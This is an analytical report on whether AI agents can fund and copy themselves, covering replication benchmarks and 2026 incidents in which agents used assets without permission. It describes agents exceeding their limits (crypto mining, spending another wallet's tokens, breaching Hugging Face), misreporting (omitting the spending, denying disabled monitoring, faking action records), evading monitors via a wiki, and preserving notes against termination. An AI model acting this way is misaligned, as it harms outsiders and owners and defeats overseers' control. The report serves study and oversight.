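| 2. Self-funding | Hold money and earn at least its running costs | Its host, or whoever controls an account that requires proof of identity |
| 3. Replicating | Start copies on new machines faster than anyone removes them | Many hosts and owners acting together |
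| 4. Adaptive | Change its own methods and code as conditions change | The same parties, if they keep finding new countermeasures |

The agent that runs the café in Stockholm is at the first level, since Andon Labs supplies everything it uses. Agents don't have to pass through the levels in order. An agent that breaks into other people's computers pays no rent for them, so it could replicate without ever covering its costs.

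### Covering the running costs

By Qu and colleagues' definition, an agent funds itself if, over some period,

expected revenue ≥ inference + cloud + tools + fees + retries

Inference means running the model. Cloud costs cover a server and storage, tools are outside services the agent buys, fees are charges for moving money, and retries are money spent on failed attempts. The amounts below are invented.

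| Daily cost | Today | If inference becomes 13 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | $20 | $1.54 |
| Cloud | $10 | $10 |
| Tools | $3 | $3 |
| Fees | $1 | $1 |
| Retries | $6 | $0.46 |
| Total | $40 | $16 |

The second column shows how a year of progress might change the agent's costs. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If retries consist entirely of wasted inference, the agent's costs drop by 60%. Most of the remaining cost is server rent, so another 13-fold fall would save less than $2 a day.

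The agent might not get even the first saving in full. Epoch AI's estimate is for a fixed level of performance, but if customers expect work as good as the newest models produce, the agent has to pay for them.

The agent's revenue may also fall, because its competitors' costs fall too. Suppose the agent takes in $50 a day and makes a $10 profit. If its costs fall and its revenue stays the same, its profit rises to $34. But if competitors cut their prices by 70% and the agent has to match them, it takes in $15 and loses $1 a day. An agent working for an ordinary company would also have advantages over one working alone, such as a bank account and a legal entity that customers can sue. But prices need not fall everywhere. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found larger budgets for AI-related projects.

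An agent can run out of money even if its average revenue exceeds its average costs. Suppose the $50 a day comes as payments of $200, with a one-in-four chance of a payment each day, and the agent starts with $400. It can then survive ten days without income, and it has about a 6% chance of receiving no payment in the first ten.

An agent that has stolen money from its owner can run for a long time without earning any. At $40 a day, a stolen $10,000 would last 250 days, and at $16 a day it would last 625. Owners therefore can't rely on a dishonest agent's lack of earning power unless they also protect their accounts.

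Cases of agents earning money on their own are modest. Qu and colleagues cite an agent whose builder reported that it published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly $29 a day, which is less than the $40 in the example. They also cite a model, MiniMax M2.5, that reportedly costs about a dollar an hour to run. Running it around the clock would have left the blogging agent less than $5 a day for everything else. Other agents with their own cryptocurrency wallets have mostly depended on issuing novelty tokens, and a change in one platform's policy could end that income.

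### Tests of paid work

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests whether AI agents can complete freelance projects. Its 240 projects come from professionals on Upwork and range from architectural drawings to animated advertisements. Half of them took the professional at least 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

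Qu and colleagues cited 2.5% as the best score at the time. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5 in July 2026. The Decoder had earlier reported 16.1%, based only on the 218 projects that evaluators could score before the US government restricted access to Fable 5 in June. Newer models have come out since July, so the best agents can probably do more now.

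We can estimate an agent's revenue, though not its profit, from its success rate. The average project was worth $632.60. If clients paid only for acceptable work, and an agent did equally well on cheap and expensive projects, it would earn on average that price multiplied by its success rate for each project it attempted.

| Agent | Success rate | Expected payment per attempt | Most it could spend per attempt |
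|---|---|---|---|
| Manus, the best at launch | 2.5% | $16 | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $50 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 |

The last column gives the testers' spending caps, which they set high enough that most projects would finish below them. Fable 5 may therefore already have earned more than it cost on such work. But a few expensive projects raise the average price. At the median price of $200, Fable 5 would have brought in only $32 per attempt.

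An agent could do better by taking only the jobs it is good at. The early successes were mostly in audio editing, logos and advertisements, report writing and data retrieval. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow field, or only some of the time, and this is their best argument that self-funding agents may not be far off.

To choose its jobs well, however, an agent has to recognize good work, and AI systems were poor at this. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace the human evaluators and tuned it on older models. The judge then approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted only 6.3%, so people would have rejected at least 65% of what the judge approved. For one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive AI-generated picture of a bathroom, although its 3D model was crude. An agent that often delivered work like this would soon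 have trouble finding clients.

An agent would also have to find those clients. The index excludes projects that need direct contact with a client, physical labour or evaluation over a long period. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, conclude that the tasks in this and two similar tests are too self-contained for a high score to show that AI can do a whole job. The café's agent does deal with customers and suppliers over months, but it has not yet made a profit, even with a human company's support.

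These experiments all involve honest work. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent built to maximize revenue may discover that spam or fraud pays better, even if nobody designed it to break the law. Tests of freelance work could therefore understate what an agent that used such methods would earn.

### Renting a server without an identity

Even a well-funded agent may have trouble getting a server, because many providers want to know who their customers are. Qu and colleagues treat accounts tied to a verified identity as a choke point for self-funding agents, but note that some services already sell cloud computing and access to models for cryptocurrency.

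In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues tested this step at Britain's AI Security Institute as part of RepliBench. Its 86 tasks cover obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out of where they are stored, installing the model on new machines, and staying there. The five models tested could rent cloud servers but struggled to pass identity checks. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

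The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. A model with only a 7% chance per attempt would meet that standard. RepliBench also scored each task separately, but an agent has to get through all of them. An agent with a 90% chance at each of eight steps would complete the whole sequence 43% of the time.

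An agent facing an identity check can pay a person to open the account, look for a provider that doesn't check, or break into a machine that somebody else has rented. An agent with administrator credentials may find it easier to start another server in its company's account, because the company has already passed the check. The company can shut that server down, but it may not notice the extra charge on a large bill. A limit on how many machines the agent can start would help even if nobody reads the bill.

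Qu and colleagues accept that cloud companies and governments can make self-sovereign agents rarer, but argue that central control affects "prevalence, not existence", since an agent can spread across providers and countries. This matters a lot to a government worried about a single dangerous agent. A business owner has more reason to be reassured, because the owner is worried about its own agent escaping its control, and identity checks can make that less likely, though not impossible.

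### When copies appear faster than people remove them

Once an agent can start copies of itself, shutting down one machine no longer stops it. Qu and colleagues' condition for persistence is

s > d

where s is the rate at which new working copies appear and d is the rate at which other people take copies down. Suppose each copy starts 0.3 new ones a day, and hosts and owners remove 20% of copies a day. The number of copies then grows by about 10% a day and doubles in a week.

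Chance matters while there are few copies, because somebody may remove the first one before it makes a second. At these rates, a single copy and all its descendants have a 67% chance of eventually dying out. With ten copies, the chance is less than 2%. An owner who acts in the first few days is therefore in a much better position than one who acts after two weeks. If removals later rose to 40% a day, 1,000 copies would take about ten weeks to dwindle to one. AISI, the institute behind RepliBench, also warns that autonomous replication may be especially difficult to reverse.

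These figures assume that people find and remove copies one at a time, but copies that depend on the same resource can all be stopped at once. If the café's agent copied itself to a dozen servers and every copy still ran on Google's Gemini model, Google could stop all twelve by closing the accounts they used.

Copies of an agent can also share a weakness if they depend on the same money. Qu and colleagues describe three ways a developer might finance the copies: each keeps its own earnings, all use one wallet, or each has a private wallet and pays the developer a share of its surplus. With a single wallet, the developer can stop all the copies from spending by withdrawing the funds. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. But some developers may want to give up control, either as an experiment or because an agent that doesn't depend on any platform is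 harder for a platform to suspend. They would then be unable to withdraw the agent's assets, though they had been best placed to do so.

### Copying onto machines with weak security

The clearest evidence of progress comes from Palisade Research, which also ran the shutdown trials with o3. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could break into a machine and install a working model there in one continuous run. They told the agent to do this and made the targets easy, giving each a single, simple security flaw and no other defences. A run succeeded if the newly installed model answered requests.

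| Model that did the work | Success when it tried | Success if a refusal counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 6% (2 of 36) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16% (6 of 37) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% (29 of 36) | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 0% (0 of 47) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% (12 of 36) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, open-weight | 19% (9 of 47) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, open-weight | 33% (16 of 48) | 27% |

Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so the rise from 6% to 81% took nine months. The targets were equally weak throughout, so the increase is good evidence that models have become better at carrying out long series of steps, but it does not show that they could get into a well-defended server.

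Air and colleagues gave the Claude and GPT models the weights of a Qwen model to install, because the agents could not reach their own weights, which are on their vendors' servers. The 81% is therefore the rate at which a frontier model set up an open-weight one, not the rate at which it copied itself. This could still matter to an owner, because if Anthropic cut off a misbehaving Claude agent, a Qwen copy that the agent had installed elsewhere would keep running.

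Refusals greatly affected some results. GPT-5.4 declined more than half the time, and the larger Qwen model declined in 77 of 124 runs. The protection refusals give depends on the user, because anyone with an open-weight model can retrain it not to refuse.

The larger Qwen model often failed after the break-in. It gained full control of the target in 64% of the runs it attempted, but went on to find the model files it was supposed to copy in only 26%. Locating files and installing software are ordinary administrative tasks, and agents are getting better at them for commercial reasons.

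Air and colleagues also let copies make further copies. They started the smaller Qwen model on a machine in Canada, and it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. Each machine already had the address of the next target, so the agents did not have to search for it. With the larger model, the success rate was 9% at the second step and 6% at the third. An agent that can keep trying may not need a high success rate. In another experiment on an isolated network, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) found that single attempts were fragile but that active copies could keep trying until an attempt succeeded.

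Security experts who spoke to Live Science were sceptical of the immediate danger. One pointed out in *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that copying a full language model is very different from copying a small computer worm. Moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably attract attention. This objection is weaker for small models, such as the smaller Qwen model, which takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Some agents in Palisade's experiment also downloaded the weights from a public website, which may look more like ordinary use.

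Hardware was a bigger limitation. Every successful open-weight copy needed at least one data-centre accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory, which most servers don't have.

### Copying onto television boxes

Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, asked whether an agent could do without such hardware. Their work for Anthropic has three main results:

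- A model with 9 billion parameters managed to get a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware.
- They split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each, and it produced 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.
- On eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, an agent using GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, spread to all eight in four of five trials. No other open-weight model they tested completed the process.

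The television boxes generated only 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a 300-word email would take about 17 minutes to write, and a freelance project that used a million tokens would take a month. A model on such devices could keep running for a long time if nobody noticed it, but it would have trouble earning money.

Copying was also easier in the experiment than it would be in real life. The imitation devices accepted connections without a login, so Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that the devices were too small to run GLM-5.2, so the model directing the copying ran on a separate server. Zhou and Freeman worry about a replicator with no central off switch, but the experiment did not produce one, because switching off that server would have stopped the spread.

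They forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2's ability at this task by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They expect small replicators to be possible soon afterwards, with numbers doubling in a matter of days. The estimate is rough and depends on one trend, and a small model that matched GLM-5.2 on imitation devices would still have to find real ones with weak security.

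Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, called the experiment "engineered to succeed". He objected that the researchers used their own software to launch the agents, told them to spread, and left the machines open (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). He is right that Anthropic's experiments did not show a small model copying itself from start to finish. Palisade's smaller Qwen model had already done that, though on data-centre hardware and against easy targets. His complaint about the instructions is less persuasive, because a criminal could give the same ones. Zhou and Freeman themselves write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*).

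In a simpler test at home, Saxton put a model with 1 billion parameters on the small computer that controls his lights and gave it a list of three devices it could use. The model tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. One household test proves little, but it shows how unreliable a model that fits on such a device can be.

If a replicator spread across household devices, owning them would offer little protection. The owner of a television box can unplug it, but has no reason to while the television works. The person whose agent started the spread would know about the problem but own none of the boxes. According to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), Anthropic's post recommends making devices harder to break into while preparing for a world in which replicators "are here to stay".

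### How good the evidence is

An October review of 19 studies, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), rated the evidence for autonomous replication lower than the evidence for most other parts of the case for losing control of AI. Three team members independently rated whether each study measured what it was meant to, covered the whole ability, and had results that would hold outside the laboratory. The team judged the overall evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", but the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", because the only two studies they assessed on it pointed in opposite directions.

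These labels describe the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the event. The review also covers only AI systems available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2. Palisade's experiment tests the whole process in a single run, which fills one gap in the evidence. It does much less to make the tests realistic, because the targets had no defences.

That gap may never close, since Uuk and colleagues suggest that realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities may be impossible under responsible research practices. For example, it would be irresponsible to release a replicating agent onto the internet to find out whether it survives. The lack of a realistic demonstration is therefore weak evidence that agents can't survive there, and it will remain weak as models improve.

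### Adapting to countermeasures

Agents at Qu and colleagues' fourth level would monitor their own profits, failures and bans, propose changes to their methods or code, test them, and reverse any that made things worse. A way of removing these agents that worked one month might therefore fail the next.

Some evidence supports a simple version of this. In Anthropic's experiments, small models left notes for later copies, and Nolan reports that the success rate for setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The models were the same but had stopped repeating each other's mistakes, which is easier than rewriting code and less likely to break anything.

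Changing its own code could harm an agent as easily as help it. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trying to improve itself can damage abilities it already had, and that small errors accumulate over long tasks. An agent without an owner has no company engineer to call in when an update goes wrong, so it has to detect and repair the fault with the same software that caused it.

### Small copies and frontier models

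The replication experiments used models that fit on one or two accelerators, or on several television boxes. The best scores on paid work came from a model that runs only in data centres. No experiment has yet combined replication with paid work.

Nolan reports that some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of 63 H100s. Renting those at an assumed $2.50 an hour each would cost about $3,800 a day, nearly a hundred times the $40 in the earlier example. A vendor can charge one customer $20 a day because it spreads the cost of the hardware over many customers. A runaway copy would have to cover the full cost itself, perhaps by running dozens of copies on the same machines, all earning money. It would first need to obtain the weights, which vendors have strong reasons to guard.

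| What the agent runs on | Hardware it must find | Ability to earn | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small open-weight model | One accelerator, or many slow devices | Probably low | Each host separately |
| A large open-weight model | A server with several accelerators | Somewhat below the frontier | Each host separately |
| A frontier model through its vendor | Only a small server | Highest | The vendor, at once |
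| A stolen frontier model | Dozens of accelerators | Highest at first, then falling behind | The data centre that hosts it |

An agent therefore faces a trade-off between earning power and independence. It can do the best work with a frontier model, but the model's vendor can stop it at any time. Running a small open-weight model avoids that risk, but the agent may not earn enough to pay for a server, which makes breaking into machines more attractive.

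Large open-weight models weaken this trade-off most. They need expensive hardware, but many companies own or rent it, and no vendor can withdraw the model. As these models improve, an agent could lose less earning power by leaving its vendor. The remaining controls would be the hosts' identity checks and security, which the agent's original owner does not run.

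## Incident reports: agents that used assets without permission

Researchers told the agents in the replication experiments to break into machines and copy themselves, but nobody told or allowed the agents in the incidents below to use the processors, tokens, web pages and accounts they took. Most of the agents in these incidents were being trained or tested by the company that made them. The company set the task, ran the model and held its weights, so it had more control than most deployers ever will.

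| Case | Task | Whose asset | How long unnoticed | Who noticed | What ended it | What could not be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, 2025 | Programming and other work with tools, in training | Its developers' processors | Not given in the developers' account | Alibaba Cloud's firewall | Also not given; the developers responded with safety training | The processor time spent on mining |
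| Test wallet, June 2026 | Get a trading app running on a test network | Somebody else's test tokens | 91 days | OpenAI, in an audit | The agent finished its task | The spending, though the tokens had little value |
| German wiki, May to July 2026 | Tests, at least one of them timed | A public wiki | 9 days by its moderator; unclear for OpenAI | The moderator | Probably a shutdown by OpenAI | Tens of hours of the moderator's time |
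| Hugging Face, July 2026 | A test of hacking skill | Hugging Face's servers, and the accounts and machines of other companies' customers | OpenAI learned of its role 11 days after the first recorded action | Hugging Face | Many agents stopped for unknown reasons, then Hugging Face shut out the rest | The copying of private data and code |

### Using up the owner's own resources

Alibaba's ROME is a model for programming and other work with software tools. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced it, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations from the developers' training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which processors do calculations to earn tokens. The developers first suspected a wrong setting or an outside attacker. But the alerts recurred at irregular times over several training runs, and when the developers checked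 the training records, they found that the alerts coincided with the agent's use of its tools. The agent had diverted processors meant for its training to mining, which none of its tasks required.

The developers owned the processors throughout, but they were paying for work they did not want. Barzel's theory predicts this kind of hidden use when an owner can't measure everything an asset does. The training results had not revealed the mining. The first warning came from a firewall separate from the training system, which is a reason not to let the agent that operates an asset also guard it.

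An agent can also spend its owner's money by using services in the owner's name. One agent ran up a $6,531 cloud bill. Cutting off an agent's access prevents further charges, but the account holder still owes the provider for what the agent has already used unless the provider waives the bill.

The asset an agent misuses may be the monitoring system itself. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. Weakening a monitor may not harm the owner immediately, but it can delay the discovery of later problems.

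### Using what belonged to outsiders

On 26 June 2026, an OpenAI research model was updating a cryptocurrency trading app and had to get it running on a test version of the Ethereum network. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, reports that the model had no funded wallet and no permission to spend tokens. After failing to get free tokens, it checked 362 wallet addresses whose recovery phrases, which work like passwords, were public, and found one with enough test tokens to pay the network's fees. Internal logs show that the model considered whether it had permission, then decided that spending the tokens was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value.

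The model finished the task and left the spending out of its final report. OpenAI discovered the spending on 25 September while auditing earlier runs, when it was too late to stop it. The loss was trivial, but an agent that reasoned the same way about a wallet with real money in it could do serious damage, and its owner could not rely on its report to find out.

The moderator of DseWiki, a German programming wiki, noticed a problem much sooner but could not stop the agents. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). According to Willison, the agents first posted on 24 May and the moderator discovered them on 2 June. From 16 June the agents made around 13,000 edits in a week. They used the pages to exchange test answers and tips on cheating and avoiding human monitors.

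Business Today (2026) reports that the moderator deleted pages one by one every evening for six weeks. On 19 June, the agents noticed that the deletions were in alphabetical order and made backup pages with names starting with "ZZZ". Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that it stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI had looked at the site. The Nightingale collective, the independent researchers who reconstructed these events, inferred that OpenAI employees had found the agents and shut them down. This is plausible, but OpenAI has not said when it learned of the episode.

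The moderator had no power over OpenAI's models, and OpenAI may not have known what the models were doing. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, but anyone can choose such a name, so the names were weak evidence of who was responsible. With a reliable way to identify an agent's operator, the moderator would have known whom to contact on 2 June.

#### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym, with some safeguards switched off to measure what its models could do. The test started tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a service meant to supply software. About 700 joined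 an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website people use to share AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model powered roughly 95% of the agents involved, and the commercially available GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

Hugging Face's records of the agents' actions cover about four and a half days, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The agents spent roughly two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems, according to the company, as quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

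The agents also used assets that belonged to neither company. OpenAI reports that they stored files in a stranger's account at another service from 9 to 13 July. They ran the attack from a machine that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal, although Modal's own platform stayed secure. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* reports that agents used exposed accounts at four or more other services. The account holders had left their login details where others could find them but had not agreed to let anyone use them.

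Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company revoked credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and found no tampering with its public models or datasets. Revoking credentials protects against further access, but it could not recover the four private code repositories and other private data that the agents had already downloaded, some of which they had placed on public pages.

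Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. A deployer that keeps a tested open-weight model in reserve can use it to investigate an agent as well as to replace one.

### Warnings that did not stop the agents

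OpenAI's staff had noticed related behaviour several times before the Hugging Face breach. This is a reason to doubt that better monitoring would prevent most unauthorised use of assets, even if owners can stop an agent as soon as they notice a problem.

| Date in 2026 | What somebody noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents were still exchanging notes a month later |
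| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, which staff traced to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of the software service | They took it offline and revoked credentials; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI had learned of Hugging Face's public statement about a breach | It contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
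| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI investigated and stopped the active tests |
| 20 July | Credentials that agents had collected matched ones stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face and began containing the damage |

The alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came 22 days after the alert of 27 June. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the sensing worked in June but the decision-making failed. Stopping the run in June might not have prevented the breach, since OpenAI could have restarted the test with the same faults, but it would have given staff a reason to find out why supposedly isolated agents were talking to each other. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded faster to some early signals.

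The people who saw the warnings had different information. Some staff knew about the message board in May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know it existed. Alerts are also easier to dismiss during a hacking test, because the agents are supposed to attack something. In the ROME case, too, the developers' first explanation was wrong, because they suspected an outsider before they suspected their own agent.

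In the wallet case, the main delay was in finding out, since nobody at OpenAI knew about the spending for three months. In the wiki case, the moderator knew within nine days, but the agents continued for almost three more weeks. An owner therefore needs to receive warnings from outsiders, recognize that its own agent is the cause, and have someone on duty willing to stop useful work before the cause is certain.

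### What it took to stop them

Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could stop its agents. On 20 July, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 parts of the software service that the agents had used to communicate. They rebuilt the compromised systems and later removed the service from that research environment.

OpenAI reported that it had stopped all work with the unreleased model's family by 23 July and locked down the weights, but it found one more version, which it shut down on 29 July. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it then had a deactivated model in encrypted storage that even its own researchers could not access.

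On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping the agents that began an attack may therefore not be enough. The owner also has to revoke whatever they collected, or the next agent can continue where the last one stopped, even if neither planned the handover.

The models that directed the attack ran on computers OpenAI controlled, so OpenAI could still cut off their compute after they had taken over accounts elsewhere. Cutting it off would not have been enough if the agents had installed an open-weight model on Hugging Face's machines, as agents did on test machines in Palisade's experiments.

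OpenAI did not end the attack on Hugging Face deliberately. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, including all those that Wijk and colleagues identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed the agents, but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. If the coordinators had kept running, Hugging Face would have had much more to deal with before OpenAI knew of its own part in the attack.

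OpenAI could also withdraw the model at fairly little cost, because it had never intended to release it and no customer's business depended on it. It kept selling GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a smaller part in the breach and which customers use with safeguards that the test lacked. Those differences may fully explain why it kept selling Sol. But a company whose main product had caused the breach would have lost far more revenue by shutting it down, and might have preferred a quick repair.

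### Persistence on a task or resource-seeking

The agents in these incidents may have kept trying to complete their tasks after running out of permitted ways to do so, or they may have sought computing power, money or access for its own sake. Either would lead an agent to take assets, but its behavior should differ once the task is over. An agent that was only trying to finish the task should have no use for what it took, while one that seeks resources for their own sake would keep them and might resist losing them.

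OpenAI's account supports persistence as an explanation. In the company's internal tests, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they had more time to work. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating or for exploring systems they were not supposed to use, and that both behaviors became more common as training went on.

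Wijk and colleagues report that each agent was limited to one specified weakness in one target and was told that it would fail if it used another approach. Agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognized that it was outside their task and unethical.

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scoring worked, since many were already sure that their tasks were impossible. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they believed that a checker would read their records and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks. Under both explanations, the agents attacked Hugging Face to do better on the test.

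How the agents used their access also fits persistence better. One of the leading agents hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test, and seemed to lose interest when others found no connection. After Hugging Face revoked the agents' access, some waited to see whether it would return, and one told the others that a credential no longer worked. In the wallet case, the model used the tokens to pay the fees and finished its task. Grigera Naón also cites a September report in which the nonprofit Transluce found that OpenAI agents had tried to break into public databases and an Australian government website to finish simple research assignments.

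ROME's mining is the strongest evidence for resource-seeking, because no programming task required it. Its developers call the mining and other unauthorized actions "instrumental side effects", which suggests they were a means to some other end. But they don't identify an end that the mining served or report whether the agent tried to keep or spend any mined tokens. The agent may simply have repeated what it had learned from examples of mining software. The case shows that an agent can divert its owner's resources to something useless for the task, but not that the agent valued those resources.

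eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* describes posts by some of the wiki agents about preserving information in case individual agents were terminated. The agents mostly preserved help with tests, although the posts look like an attempt to survive. An agent that expects its run to end before the problem is solved has reason to leave notes for others, even if it doesn't care about its own survival.

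The agents' cooperation is also hard to explain as persistence if each agent wanted only to raise its own score. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Wijk and colleagues found that agents were generally inclined to help their peers, and OpenAI traces the unofficial message boards to training in which cooperation had been useful. The agents could therefore have been persistently pursuing a shared goal that nobody had given them.

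The evidence favours persistence, at least for the wallet and the Hugging Face breach. It is weaker on what agents would do with stolen assets after succeeding, because so many of the agents in the breach stopped before finishing. The October cases also leave the question open. OpenAI suggested that the agents that weakened its monitoring might have been persistent in a "benign" way, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

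The best remedy depends on the agent's motive. Removing impossible tasks, letting an agent report failure without penalty and limiting how long it may work should all help if the agent is just persistent in pursuing its task. They would do less if it wanted resources for their own sake. Outsiders lose the same assets in either case.

#### How the agents reacted to a threat

The breach is also some evidence on whether an AI agent behaves better when it has something to lose. The agents expected to fail the test if anyone saw that they had cheated, so many looked for ways to hide it. Wijk and colleagues estimate that at least 20% of the agents in their data showed clear interest in tampering with records of their actions, and that about 7% used a technique for faking parts of those records. The faked parts that the researchers found were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was always to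 deceive the automated scorer, not people.

The sample includes only agents that used the message board, so it can't show how often the threat worked. Most of the tens of thousands of agents in the test didn't use the board, and some of them may have obeyed the rules because they expected to fail if they broke them. But the result fits the concern that an agent with something to lose may hide its conduct instead of improving it. Owners also can't assume that agents deceive only machines, because the model in the wallet case left the spending out of a report meant for people.

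### What the reports leave out

OpenAI's public list had 19 incidents by mid-October. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had documented 44 cases from major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These counts depend on who looked, what they considered an incident and what companies allowed them to see. OpenAI appears in most of the cases described here, but another company might have had as many incidents and published fewer.

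OpenAI did not disclose the wiki episode until Reuters reported it. Nolan reports that no American law required disclosure, while the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the worst within two. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when. OpenAI then promised a voluntary framework for reporting such incidents. The framework may produce more reports, but OpenAI could still decide which incidents it covers.

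Outsiders found further cases once they knew what to look for. Fortune (2026) reported in September that independent researchers had identified several more websites where agents apparently built by OpenAI had posted messages or shared data. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers who kept finding new ones. They could find only agents that had left public traces, so they would miss any that misused a private account or covered their tracks well.

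Nobody knows what fraction of cases companies discover and publish. If it is one in four, 19 published incidents would imply 76 in all, and if it is one in twenty, 380. The wallet case is a reason to suspect that the fraction is low for small misuses, because OpenAI discovered it only by going back over old runs.

Independent investigators also depend on the companies they investigate. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they accepted free use of its models for the analysis. OpenAI limited them to a range of dates that excluded the later compromise of its own systems, and it could remove non-public information from their report. They also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They acknowledge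 that it made mistakes and that they could not rule out deliberate deception.

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups need to stay on good terms with a company to keep their access. Wijk and colleagues write that they were aware of this pressure but stand by their conclusions. Their findings are still more useful than a company's account alone, and differ from OpenAI's on what the agents were trying to gain. But these findings cannot replace an investigation whose scope the company doesn't control.

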